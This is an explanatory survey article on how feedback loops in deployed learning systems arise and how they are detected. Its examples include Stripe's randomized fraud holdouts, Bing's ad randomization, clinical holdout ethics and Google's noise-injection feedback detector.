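# Detecting feedback loops in deployed learning systems

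## What a feedback loop is and why ordinary monitoring misses it

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a causal path from a model's outputs back to the data that the model, or its successor, later learns from or takes as input. Such loops arise wherever people act on predictions. Banks set interest rates by credit scores, drivers follow traffic forecasts, and viewers watch much of what a video site recommends, so the resulting records partly reflect the model's influence. Operators commonly retrain on those records, but they can't easily tell from the records alone how much the model has affected them. Engineers and researchers have tried various ways to estimate this effect in search engines, fraud filters and, more recently, AI assistants.

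Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give a deliberately simple example. A search engine trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to recognize "newsy" results, those relevant to people who want the news. In the historical data, newsy pages had a high click-through rate (the share of people shown a result who click on it), so the classifier learns to treat a high rate as a sign of news. The engine then features the pages that score well. More people notice a featured page and click on it, which raises its click-through rate. The classifier gives the page a higher score next time, even if it contains no news, and the engine features it even more.

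This loop runs without retraining. The classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, and only one of its inputs changes. If the engine later trains a new classifier on the same click logs, the inflated clicks also become training examples.

### The two links

A feedback loop needs two links. The model's outputs must change people or records, and the changed records must return as training data or input. Weather forecasting lacks the first link because a forecast of rain does not cause rain, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A weather service can therefore retrain on its rainfall records without creating a loop. A bank may lack the second link. Suppose it charges a risky-looking applicant a higher rate, the rate pushes the applicant into default, and the bank never uses that default to train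 or test a model. The applicant is worse off, but Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this a loop only if someone reuses the outcome.

Detecting a loop therefore requires showing both that users respond to the model and that their responses reach the next training set. An experiment on users can show the first but leave the second open, while an inventory of the training data can show that it includes user responses without showing whether the model influenced them.

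### Selecting the data and changing the world

Some loops work by selection, meaning the model's decisions determine which cases anyone gets to observe. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it never learns which refusals were mistaken. Similarly, hiring models learn only about the people the company hired, and crime-prediction models learn mostly from crimes recorded where the police already patrol.

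People can also drop out of the data by leaving. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognizers that work badly for non-native speakers, who stop using them, so that the recognizers then receive data only from native speakers. They also simulated a recommender in which a user who does not get a certain recommendation leaves and is replaced by a new user, who is more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. The first group began with 496 users and the second with 504, but members of the second were on average less interested in the item. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 users.

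Other loops change people or outcomes. A higher interest rate makes default more likely. A news feed shifts its readers' opinions. A borrower who knows the scoring rule opens several credit lines to look better on paper, without being any more able to repay. In these cases, even complete records can describe people or outcomes that the model has changed. These loops need a different detection method from those that leave gaps in the records. An investigator can fill a selection gap by observing some of the cases the model would have excluded, but detecting a change in behaviour requires a comparison with people the model did not affect. Lending can involve both selection gaps and changes in behaviour.

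### Feedback as a difference between two outcomes

Wager and colleagues define feedback for a single case as the difference between two predictions:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

The first term is the model's next prediction, given that it published its current one. The second is the next prediction it would have made if it had never published any. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because only one of them can happen.

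For example, a page might score 0.60 on Monday and 0.75 on Tuesday. If it would have scored 0.65 on Tuesday with Monday's score kept secret, the feedback is 0.10. If it would have reached 0.75 anyway because a big story broke overnight, the feedback is zero. The log contains the same two scores in both cases, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase is feedback.

A correlation between successive predictions does not reveal a feedback loop either. Today's and tomorrow's scores almost always correlate strongly because a news site today is still a news site tomorrow, and trends and chance fluctuations add to the correlation. Switching the model off would show what happens without its influence, but predictive models often sit deep inside larger systems, and it may be unclear what the system should do without them. Engineers therefore make smaller randomized changes, such as letting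 a random share of cases bypass the model or adding a small amount of known noise to its predictions.

### Drift alarms and accuracy checks

Most operators already watch for drift, which is any change over time in the data a model receives. This definition is too broad to separate feedback loops from other causes of drift. Barboza (2026) observes in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions refer to a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and do not distinguish which part of the underlying process changed. The same alarm can therefore go off when a population ages or when a model alters its own patients' treatment. Researchers call drift caused by a model's own outputs "performative drift", though "model-caused drift" is plainer.

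Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested two standard detectors on simulated data with a self-fulfilling loop, in which similar cases became more common whenever the model gave a case the favoured label. When the model itself drove the loop, ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data, detected the change at all but the weakest setting, but it could not have distinguished that change from one with an outside cause. DDM, which monitors the model's errors, missed the loop in every scenario because it signals only when errors rise, and here the loop made them fall.

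Once the loop had run its course, the data stopped changing, although the model's influence was still fully present in them. An alarm that looks for changes in the data would therefore detect nothing if it were installed at that stage.

Their own detector intervenes by replacing the model's predictions with an arbitrary checkerboard of labels and swapping the labels at regular intervals. It tests whether cases multiply where the imposed label favours them. When there was no loop, it raised a false alarm in at most a fifth of runs. It requires the operator to give some cases deliberately wrong predictions, and it failed on a credit-card dataset in which only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class. All the loops in these tests were artificial, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a live system.

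Monitoring accuracy can also miss a feedback loop. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. A model predicts who will survive six months, and the hospital treats only those with good prospects, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. This widens the gap in survival between the two groups, and the model's measured discrimination, its ability to rank survivors above non-survivors, is as good as before or better.

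A hospital also cannot assume that a rise in discrimination means harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, in which a model reserves treatment for patients with good prospects. There, a rise in discrimination means harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but benefit if it used to treat no one. Someone who has the accuracy figures but doesn't know the earlier treatment policy cannot tell which.

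Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, make the same point about forecasts over time. A shop's model predicts a shortage, the shop restocks early, and sales stay flat, as they would have if demand had been steady. They propose storing the model version, the forecast, the rule that acted on it and the action taken with each outcome, though they concede that such a log records the intervention but does not measure its effect.

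### Where repeated retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study what happens when operators keep retraining on data that their models have influenced. They drop the usual assumption that data come from one fixed distribution, and write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each retraining finds the model with the lowest error on the data that resulted from deploying the previous one. A model is stable if retraining on the data from its own deployment returns the same model.

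Their example uses biased coins, with numbers added here for illustration. Each coin is visibly marked plus or minus. Without a model's influence, plus coins land heads 70 percent of the time and minus coins 30 percent. A model forecasts the probability of heads as 0.5 + θ for plus coins and 0.5 − θ for minus coins. Its forecasts then raise the actual probability by θ/4 for plus coins and lower it by θ/4 for minus coins. The first model, trained before any forecasts affect the coins, has θ = 0.2. Deploying it makes plus coins land heads 75 percent of the time, so the next model, trained on the new results, has θ = 0.25. The one after that has θ = 0.2625, and with further retraining θ settles at about 0.267. In general, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the coin's own bias (0.2 here) and ε is the strength of the model's influence (0.25 here).

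Error is lowest at a different point, μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4 in this case. That model predicts a 90 percent chance of heads for plus coins, which actually land heads 80 percent of the time. The overstated forecast makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict, and the mean squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. The theory defines the "best" model solely by lowest error, and a model can lower its error by changing the outcomes it predicts.

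Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a model near the best one if the error function is suitably curved and the data shift only a little when the model changes. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only model that retraining would leave unchanged has the highest error of any model.

Retraining can converge on an item's intrinsic quality even when predictions strongly influence the data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a platform whose predictions partly determine what people watch. In the basic version, each new prediction equals α times an item's intrinsic quality plus β times the previous prediction. If clicks depend 10 percent on quality and 90 percent on ranking (α = 0.1, β = 0.9), retraining still converges on quality because the error shrinks by a tenth each round.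 Halving the error takes seven retrainings, and reducing it to below a tenth of its starting value takes 22. If β is 1 or more, predictions converge only when training also penalizes large values. The result assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, so it does not cover a bank that stops lending to a whole class of applicants.

The same rule suggests a simple way to detect a loop. Successive changes in the model shrink by the factor β, so three consecutive versions would be enough to calculate the loop's strength. Hardt shows that this calculation fails when the outside world also drifts, as it does for most deployed systems.

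### Harmful and useful loops

Whether a loop does harm depends on how it affects people and whether later records can correct its mistakes. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 percent. The model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a transplant patient with lung failure, so the hospital denies the patient ECMO. The patient dies, as do others like them, and the retrained model predicts 0 percent for such patients. Because the hospital keeps denying them ECMO, the data can't include a survivor who would contradict the prediction.

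Their contrasting example is a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the fall, so the warning looks like an error. This loop is useful because the model's purpose was to prevent the event it predicted. It becomes dangerous if a retrained model learns from those records that such patients were never at risk.

A feedback loop can also correct a model's errors. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest because of a skewed measurement. Its recommendations kept generating new clicks, which gradually replaced the faulty data, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared.

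The strength of a loop also depends on how people use the model's predictions. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) associates self-reinforcing loops with heavy use of predictions and close adherence to them. This can happen when house buyers follow a price model that is later trained on their purchases.

### How an assistant's outputs return to its training

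Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT have very large audiences, and people can copy their text anywhere. Developers first train the underlying model to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. They then train it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to raise a score (the reward signal). An assistant's outputs can re-enter training at each of these stages. The retraining cycle is the time from one deployed version to the next version trained on newer data, and a warning that arrives after the cycle ends is too late for the new version.

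Feedback loops can form through users' reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns while in use from users' reactions, each scored from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for an exactly right one. A later version of the scoring prompt first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, and excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for mere effort. This precaution is sensible, but even a clear verdict is a response to something the assistant wrote, so if the assistant's manner changes what people approve of, the scores change too.

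Developers also reuse model outputs directly as training examples for later models, which can pass on a habit unintentionally. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an increasing use of goblin metaphors across several model generations. The increase did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric.

The longest route from a model's output back to training data runs through the web. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on one in ten pages sampled in July 2026, and on 35 percent of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher count by the firm Graphite, about half of new articles. Graphite looked only at articles and listicles from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training data. Both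 counts rely on detection software. They show that model-written text is available to collect, but not which models wrote it or how much of it any developer keeps after filtering.

Hardt gives a reason to worry less about this route. If a third of each new training set came from the previous model and the rest from people, a third of that model's deviation from human writing would pass to its successor and a ninth to the one after, shrinking towards zero. Keeping all the old text in the pool slows the decline. The calculation assumes that models do not change how people write. If people pick up an assistant's phrasing, their new text carries its influence too, and filtering out machine-written pages will not remove it.

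## Letting a random share of cases past the model: Stripe's fraud filter

Once a fraud filter blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Stripe, which processes online payments for hundreds of thousands of businesses, ran into this problem when it retrained its filter. Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, recorded in 2018, describes what went wrong and why the company began deliberately letting some suspected fraud through.

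Stripe's model scores each payment by the risk that the cardholder will later dispute it as fraud. It uses thousands of signals, such as whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card. In Manapat's account, engineers train a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and test it on October's. They leave out November and December because cardholders need time to notice and dispute a charge. The model tests well, so Stripe starts to block every payment that scores above 50. A year later, the engineers train a second model on newer data, with the same algorithm and signals. It does much worse in testing, and it does badly in live use too.

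The main cause of the drop was the first model, which had blocked the fraud it recognized. Those payments had no outcome, so the second model had to learn mostly from fraud that the first one had missed. Manapat agrees that fraudsters also change their tactics, but not enough to explain such a large drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's filter, Senthil Nathan lists three major problems in building it, one of which is how to measure performance and get training data when the system itself changes the outcomes.

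Without these outcomes, Stripe also could not answer simpler questions. If a business complained that the filter was turning away good customers, Stripe could not tell how many of the blocked payments were legitimate, or what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70.

### One blocked payment in twenty

Manapat's first remedy is to let through a random 5 percent of the payments that the filter would have blocked and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute. These payments form a holdout, a randomly chosen share of cases that the model does not influence.

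He works through an example with invented numbers. The model scores a million payments and gives 100,000 of them more than 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are really fraud, is therefore about 80 percent. Each payment in the sample stands for 20, so the 4,000 frauds stand for about 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through as usual, which makes 90,000 in all. A filter that blocked everything above 50 would catch 80,000 of them, so its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 0.89. (While the experiment runs, Stripe actually stops only 76,000, because it has let 4,000 through.)

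Real fraud is much rarer than the 9 percent in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000.

The example also shows how a random sample can expose a loop. Without the sample, Stripe's records would contain 10,000 frauds among 900,000 completed payments, or 1.1 percent. With it, the estimated fraud rate is 9 percent. The difference is fraud that the filter blocks, which would be missing from the next model's training data. Engineers can measure how much this harms the next model by training one version on the filtered records alone and another with the random sample included, then testing both on data that represent all payments.

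To make the data representative, Manapat gives each payment from the sample a weight of 20 in training and testing, and every other completed payment a weight of 1. Most disputes take up to about two months to arrive, so the outcomes aren't available until then. That is soon enough for a model retrained once a year, but a company that retrained every month would have trained one or two more models in the meantime.

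### Spending the fraud budget near the threshold

Letting through 5 percent of payments at every score above the threshold is wasteful. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through costs money and reveals little, whereas a payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows the engineers to incur $10,000 of fraud a month for evaluation. They would learn most by spending it near the threshold, so he proposes a curve that lets through many payments at 51, fewer at 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100.

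The height of this curve at a given score is the payment's propensity, the known probability that the system lets it through. For every payment, Stripe logs an identifier, the score, the propensity, the decision the filter would normally have made and the decision it actually made. Stripe adds the outcome later, if there is one. This is called counterfactual logging because the company can use the log to estimate the results of policies it never adopted.

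Manapat illustrates it with a handful of payments. Each one that goes through gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity.

| Score | Propensity | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allowed, legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allowed, fraudulent | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | Blocked, outcome unknown | None |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Allowed, legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Allowed, fraudulent | 5 |

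The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision of blocking above 50 is 5/9, or 0.56. The fraud in the table has a total weight of 6, of which 5 lies above the threshold, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. On the same rows, blocking above 62 would raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 5/6, while blocking above 40 would give a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1. Engineers can evaluate any number of new models on such a log in the same way, whereas an A/B test, which splits live traffic between versions, covers only the versions they run.

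### Why the weights work, and where they fail

The method is called inverse propensity weighting. A payment with propensity p has a probability p of going through, in which case it counts 1/p times. Otherwise it counts zero times. On average it therefore counts

p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,

exactly as it would if Stripe observed every payment. The weighted totals are correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

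The error depends heavily on the propensity. If Stripe lets each payment through independently of the others, each fraud with propensity p adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total. With 80,000 frauds and a propensity of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 1,230, or less than 2 percent of the total. If instead 10,000 frauds score 100 and each has a propensity of one in 10,000, Stripe lets one of them through on average. More than a third of the time, it lets none through and estimates that there were no such frauds. The estimate is 10,000 if it lets one through and 20,000 if it lets two through.

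Stripe ran into this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a single payment with a very large weight entered or left the window, and an engineer could have mistaken such a jump for a change in fraud. A flatter curve gives steadier figures but lets more fraud through. Manapat recommends measuring an estimate's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the log at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the figure. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how widely the results vary.

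The calculation also assumes that the logged events are independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent. Manapat's solution is to make one random decision for the whole checkout session, so that either all of its attempts go through or none do.

Weighting can't help if the propensity is zero. If a company always blocks payments from a certain country, it never learns how any of them would have turned out, so the log has no outcomes to weight. The calculation still produces a precision and a recall, but they describe only the payments that had some chance of going through. Very small propensities cause nearly as much trouble, which is one obstacle to using this method on a language model's whole replies.

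### Random scores in Bing's advertising system

Manapat says that Stripe adapted its method from a Microsoft and Facebook paper about advertising. His description fits *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which reports experiments on the system that places ads in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. That system scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by an estimate of how likely users are to click on the ad. An ad must reach a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear in the prominent part of the page instead of the sidebar.

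Ordinary logs from such a system can be misleading. In one sample, users clicked on the second ad 7.5 percent of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2 percent of the time when it had a low one. But when Bottou and colleagues split the pages into two groups by the second ad's own predicted rate, users in both groups clicked on the second ad less often when the top ad's predicted rate was high. They suggest the overall difference probably arose because people who are searching for something to buy click more on every ad. Other hidden causes could reverse the result again, and only randomization rules them all out.

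They therefore multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number. It averaged 1, and 95 percent of the time it fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks they recorded 22 million pages. To estimate what a different reserve policy would have done, they gave each page the weight

w = P*(m) / P(m),

where m is the multiplier that the page received, P(m) its probability density in the experiment and P*(m) its density under the proposed policy. A page whose multiplier would have been twice as likely under the new policy counts twice. This is importance sampling, and Stripe's weighting is the special case in which the proposed policy would certainly have let the payment through, so that the numerator is 1.

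Bottou and colleagues checked the estimates against a second group of pages, for which they actually lowered the reserves by about 18 percent, and the results matched closely. They also compared the experimental pages with normal ones and found that randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This suggests that small random changes to a setting can be much cheaper than letting suspected fraud through.

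They dealt with very large weights by "clipping", which meant dropping the few pages whose weights exceeded a limit, and then calculated the most that those pages could have added to the result. This separates uncertainty caused by a small sample from uncertainty caused by rarely trying the conditions in question. Collecting more data in the same way reduces the first, but the operator has to change the randomization to reduce the second. A fraud team that almost never lets through payments scoring 100 has the second problem.

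### Slower loops through users and advertisers

The Bing estimates describe what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to the new policy. Bottou and colleagues randomized individual pages regardless of who saw them, so the same person could see pages with high and low reserves on the same day. Someone who saw too many irrelevant ads might learn over several weeks to ignore them, or switch to another search engine, and advertisers might change their bids. Comparing pages doesn't reveal these reactions. With this design, Bottou and colleagues could only watch for warning signs, such as falling scores from people who rated the relevance of the ads.

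For slower reactions they borrowed a method from physics, assuming that Bing changes a setting so gradually that advertisers always have time to settle on their best bids. The first step is to estimate how much each advertiser values a click. If a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks for $20 more, an advertiser who is content with the current bid presumably values a click at about $2. Advertisers expect to pay according to what they bid, so Bing can't randomize bids, but it can randomize its own click estimates. This has the same effect on which ads appear because the system multiplies each bid by the click estimate.

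These values can be used to calculate how each advertiser would adjust its bid after a small change in the setting. The total effect on revenue, for example, is the direct effect of the change plus the effects of the adjusted bids. The calculation covers only small changes and advertisers with enough data, and it assumes that they bid rationally. Measuring users' reactions would require further experiments. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that the programme had "not yet been fully realized", so it remains a proposal for measuring slow loops, unlike their method for single pages, which they tested.

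### Random articles on a news site

Recommenders can use random traffic much as Stripe does. If a site shows some users randomly chosen items, their clicks form "open-loop" data, meaning that no model influenced what they saw. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) used a public dataset of this kind from Yahoo! in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*. Yahoo! had shown randomly chosen news articles to visitors to its front page for 15 days.

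They reconstructed what a deployed recommender would have recorded. They prepared the recommender on one day's data, then went through the next day's visits one by one. If the recommender would have chosen the article that Yahoo! had shown at random, they kept the record and updated the recommender. Otherwise they discarded the record. They then trained and tested new models on the remaining records and compared the results with those from fully random data. They repeated the experiment ten times.

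Two of the models, BPR and WARP, learn to rank articles that a reader clicked above articles that the reader did not click. On random data, WARP scored 0.240 and BPR 0.222 on a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. On records selected by a deployed BPR model, BPR scored higher, at 0.852 to WARP's 0.839. A company that relied on those records would have chosen BPR, the model that resembled the one it already had. But the differences between the two models are smaller than the margins of error, so the reversal is weak evidence. The increase in both models' scores on the selected data is clearer, and probably arises because those records concentrate on fewer articles, which makes clicks easier to predict.

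Jadidinejad and colleagues then let the deployed model explore by sometimes choosing articles it did not rank first. BPR's advantage disappeared (0.796 against 0.797), and they conclude that exploration brings evaluation closer to the random benchmark. But when the deployed model recommended popular articles, exploration widened BPR's lead from 0.002 to 0.032. The experiment is stronger evidence for the general idea that exploration broadens the data than for any claim about which model will perform better.

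### What random traffic misses

A gap between random and normal traffic shows that the model is selecting the data, but not how people would behave if the model had never influenced them. Manapat describes his goal as estimating what the world would look like without any blocking, but the random sample can't provide that estimate. If fraudsters have learned to make small purchases to avoid the filter, they will still make small purchases when Stripe randomly lets them through. Similarly, a reader whose tastes have shifted after months of recommendations still has those tastes when shown a randomly chosen article. Comparing the two kinds of traffic doesn't reveal the changed behaviour because it is present in both.

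Such a change could not have appeared in the Yahoo! experiment, because the readers had already clicked and the researchers only chose which clicks to keep.

Detecting lasting changes requires keeping the same people away from the model long enough for their behaviour to diverge. Some companies already randomize by person. *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023), from the food-delivery company Deliveroo, describes tests in late 2022 that exempted a group of users from a rule that triggers 3DS, an extra identity check on card payments, so that Deliveroo could compare them with users still subject to the rule. The exemption covered one rule at a time, and the tests ran within a single quarter. This design is suitable for judging a rule, but a quarter may be too short to reveal a change in habits.

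### Exploration in current payment systems

Uniform random exploration remains common in industry. *Epsilon-greedy* systems choose a random action in a fixed share of cases, ε, and the action the model ranks highest in the rest. According to *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025), uniform exploration is popular in recommenders because it is simple to build and works with both daily batches of data and complex models.

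The payments company Adyen uses exploration to choose among measures that make banks more likely to authorize a payment. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2024) compares random exploration at rates of 1, 4 and 6 percent with SquareCB, a method that tries promising actions more often than poor ones. Each version handled 5 percent of Adyen's traffic over four weeks. The best SquareCB version raised overall performance by 0.1 percent, and SquareCB's exploratory choices did 11 percent better than random ones.

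However, the next model performed 0.2 percent worse when trained on SquareCB's records than on those from random exploration. Under SquareCB, 93.5 percent of the recorded payments succeeded, compared with 87.4 percent under random exploration, so the next model had fewer failures to learn from. Vangara and Egg describe this as a feedback loop in which a better policy produces poorer training data. They trained without inverse propensity weights and plan to study weighting next. Stripe's curve also explores unevenly, and without the weights it could distort the training data in a similar way.

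Adyen's figures also show why a log should record the actual propensity of each action and not just the exploration rate. Adyen set a nominal rate of 1 percent but departed from the model's favourite only 0.7 percent of the time, because a random choice sometimes lands on the favourite. With two possible actions and ε = 0.01, the favourite has a propensity of 0.995 and the alternative 0.005. An engineer who entered 0.01 for the alternative would give it half the correct weight.

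### Who bears the cost

Exploration can harm businesses, which normally lose the money from a sale when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment. A payment company that lets suspected fraud through for its own evaluation therefore has to decide who should cover the loss. Exploration also helps people whose legitimate purchases the filter would have refused. In Manapat's example, these purchases made up 1,000 of the 5,000 payments in the sample.

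The objection is more serious in medicine. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues consider withholding a model's risk scores from some patients' doctors. These patients could still receive all the usual treatments, and the hospital would retrain the model only on their data. Without this holdout group, the new model could underestimate patients' risk, as in the earlier example of blood-pressure warnings. Avoiding a holdout can therefore harm patients too, potentially everyone the model scores.

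Chislett and colleagues reach different conclusions about holdouts for two medical models. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the coming year. Family doctors consider its score along with many other factors, so withholding it from some patients is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a missed alarm can be fatal. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout for this model a gross violation of research ethics, even if patients consent.

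Asking for consent also weakens the experiment, because volunteers may differ from other patients in ways that bias the new model. Randomly choosing whole hospitals or districts avoids treating neighbouring patients differently, but it makes care depend on where people live, and the chosen places may not represent the rest of the country.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) defends holdouts mainly because there is often no workable alternative. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, even if the hospital has recorded every treatment. The paper accepts that in some settings it would be wrong to leave even one patient without a score, in which case the hospital has to use a less accurate model.

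## Adding known noise to predictions: Google's feedback detector

A holdout leaves some cases without the model's prediction. Wager and colleagues at Google proposed a detector that gives every case a prediction but adds a small amount of random noise to each one. The operator records the noise, and if it affects the model's later predictions, the model is influencing its own inputs.

The problem came from Google's advertising business. In their published reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, the researchers describe a classifier for "shoppiness", a property of a search query paired with an ad. Human raters label perhaps 100,000 pairs, and the search-ads team trains the classifier on these labels, with click-through rate as one of the inputs. An engineer on another team hears about the classifier and decides to show seller ratings beside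 shoppy ads. If the ratings attract clicks, the classifier scores those ads as even shoppier the following week. Concern about such loops had delayed some collaborations between Google's teams. The search-ads team couldn't rely on accuracy checks to detect them, because it had no human labels after the first batch.

The noise method doesn't require the team to know every route a loop could take. If the team did know, it could switch off the rules involved and see what changed, but in a large company classifiers feed into one another, and nobody can list all the routes in advance.

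### One round of the experiment

The classifier's scores are log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the estimated probability that a pair is shoppy. A score of 0 means 50 percent, and a score of 0.1 means about 52.5 percent.

In the simplest version, the operator flips a coin for each of 100,000 pairs to decide whether to add 0.1 to its score or subtract 0.1. Other teams receive only the altered scores. A week later, the click-through rates have changed, and the classifier calculates new scores. The operator then compares the average new score of the raised pairs with that of the lowered pairs. A holiday or a change in fashion affects both groups equally, because the coin flip is the only difference between them. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the published scores must have affected the classifier's inputs, directly or indirectly.

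Suppose the new averages differ by 0.06. A gap of 0.2 between the published scores has produced a gap of 0.06 a week later, so the loop has a slope of 0.3. Wager and colleagues write this linear case as

ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + β(ŷₜ + νₜ),

where νₜ is the noise and β the slope. They estimate β by regressing the next prediction on the noise, which amounts to

β̂ = Cov(νₜ, ŷₜ₊₁) / Var(νₜ).

Unlike the current prediction, the noise has no connection with anything else that affects the next score, because it came from a random-number generator.

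The standard error of the estimate is

s / (σ√n),

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the next predictions apart from the effect of the noise, σ is the spread of the noise, and n is the number of cases. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, it is 0.5/(0.1 × 316), or about 0.016. A slope of 0.3 would be unmistakable. A slope of 0.044 would give a significant result at the 5 percent level about 80 percent of the time, while a slope of 0.01 would usually go unnoticed. Halving the noise doubles the standard error, and the operator would need four times as many cases to make up for it.

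The click-through rates update every week, so the team could detect a loop within a week or two, long before it trains another classifier.

### Allowing for the current prediction

An s of 0.5 is realistic only if the operator first accounts for differences between pairs. Some pairs are obviously shoppy and others obviously aren't, so the raw scores might have a spread of 2, which would give a standard error of 0.063.

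Much of that spread is predictable, because a pair with a high score this week will probably have a high score next week. The operator can calculate the average next score for each current score, subtract it from the actual next score, and regress only the remainder on the noise. If the remainder has a spread of 0.5, the standard error falls back to 0.016. Getting the same improvement from more data would take 16 times as many cases. Wager and colleagues prove that no other linear, unbiased estimator is more precise if the remainder has the same spread at every score.

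### Fitting a curve with a jump

Real loops are unlikely to follow a straight line. If another team displays seller ratings only for ads that score above 0, moving a score from −0.05 to 0.05 switches the ratings on, but moving it from 2.0 to 2.1 changes nothing. Wager and colleagues therefore replace βy with a curve f(y), the boost that a published score of y gives to the next score. They first estimate μ(ŷₜ), the average next score for pairs whose current score is ŷₜ. Then they choose f to make the two sides of this equation match as closely as possible:

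ŷₜ₊₁ − μ(ŷₜ) = f(ŷₜ + νₜ) − (average of f over all the noise the pair might have received).

The right-hand side is the extra boost a pair received because of its particular noise. Suppose scores above 0 get a boost of 0.2 and all others get none. A pair with a true score of −0.05 appears as either 0.05 or −0.15, depending on the coin flip. Its boost is 0.2 or 0, compared with an average of 0.1, so its next score should be 0.1 higher or lower than expected. A pair with a true score of 2 gets a boost of 0.2 either way, so only pairs close to the threshold can be used to detect the jump.

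In practice, f is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, plus a jump at 0. The fitting still uses ordinary linear regression, which helped win over Google managers wary of running untested algorithms on live servers. But the team must decide in advance where to allow a jump. Wager and colleagues had strong reasons to expect one at 0 and no large ones elsewhere. An operator who doesn't know the thresholds other teams use could fit a smooth curve over an important jump.

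Adding noise also can't reveal a boost that every pair receives regardless of its score. Adding 0.2 to the whole curve changes both terms on the right-hand side equally, so their difference stays the same. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, so their curve shows how feedback varies with the score, but not the full difference between publishing predictions and never publishing any. Measuring that difference would require something like a holdout.

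In simulations, the method accurately recovered all six curves it was tested on, including one with no feedback. Each simulation had 100,000 pairs of old and new predictions, with a natural spread of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25. The estimates were less precise at high scores, which were rare in the data.

### A pilot with a planted loop

The pilot study used a classifier from Google's search engine and about 100,000 data points from its logs. Wager and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the data and used the other half to simulate feedback. They created the feedback with half a dozen rules, each of which raised a certain input by a random amount in the next period if that input was high and the published score was above 0. They simulated five periods and added noise with a spread of 0.1 to the predictions in each.

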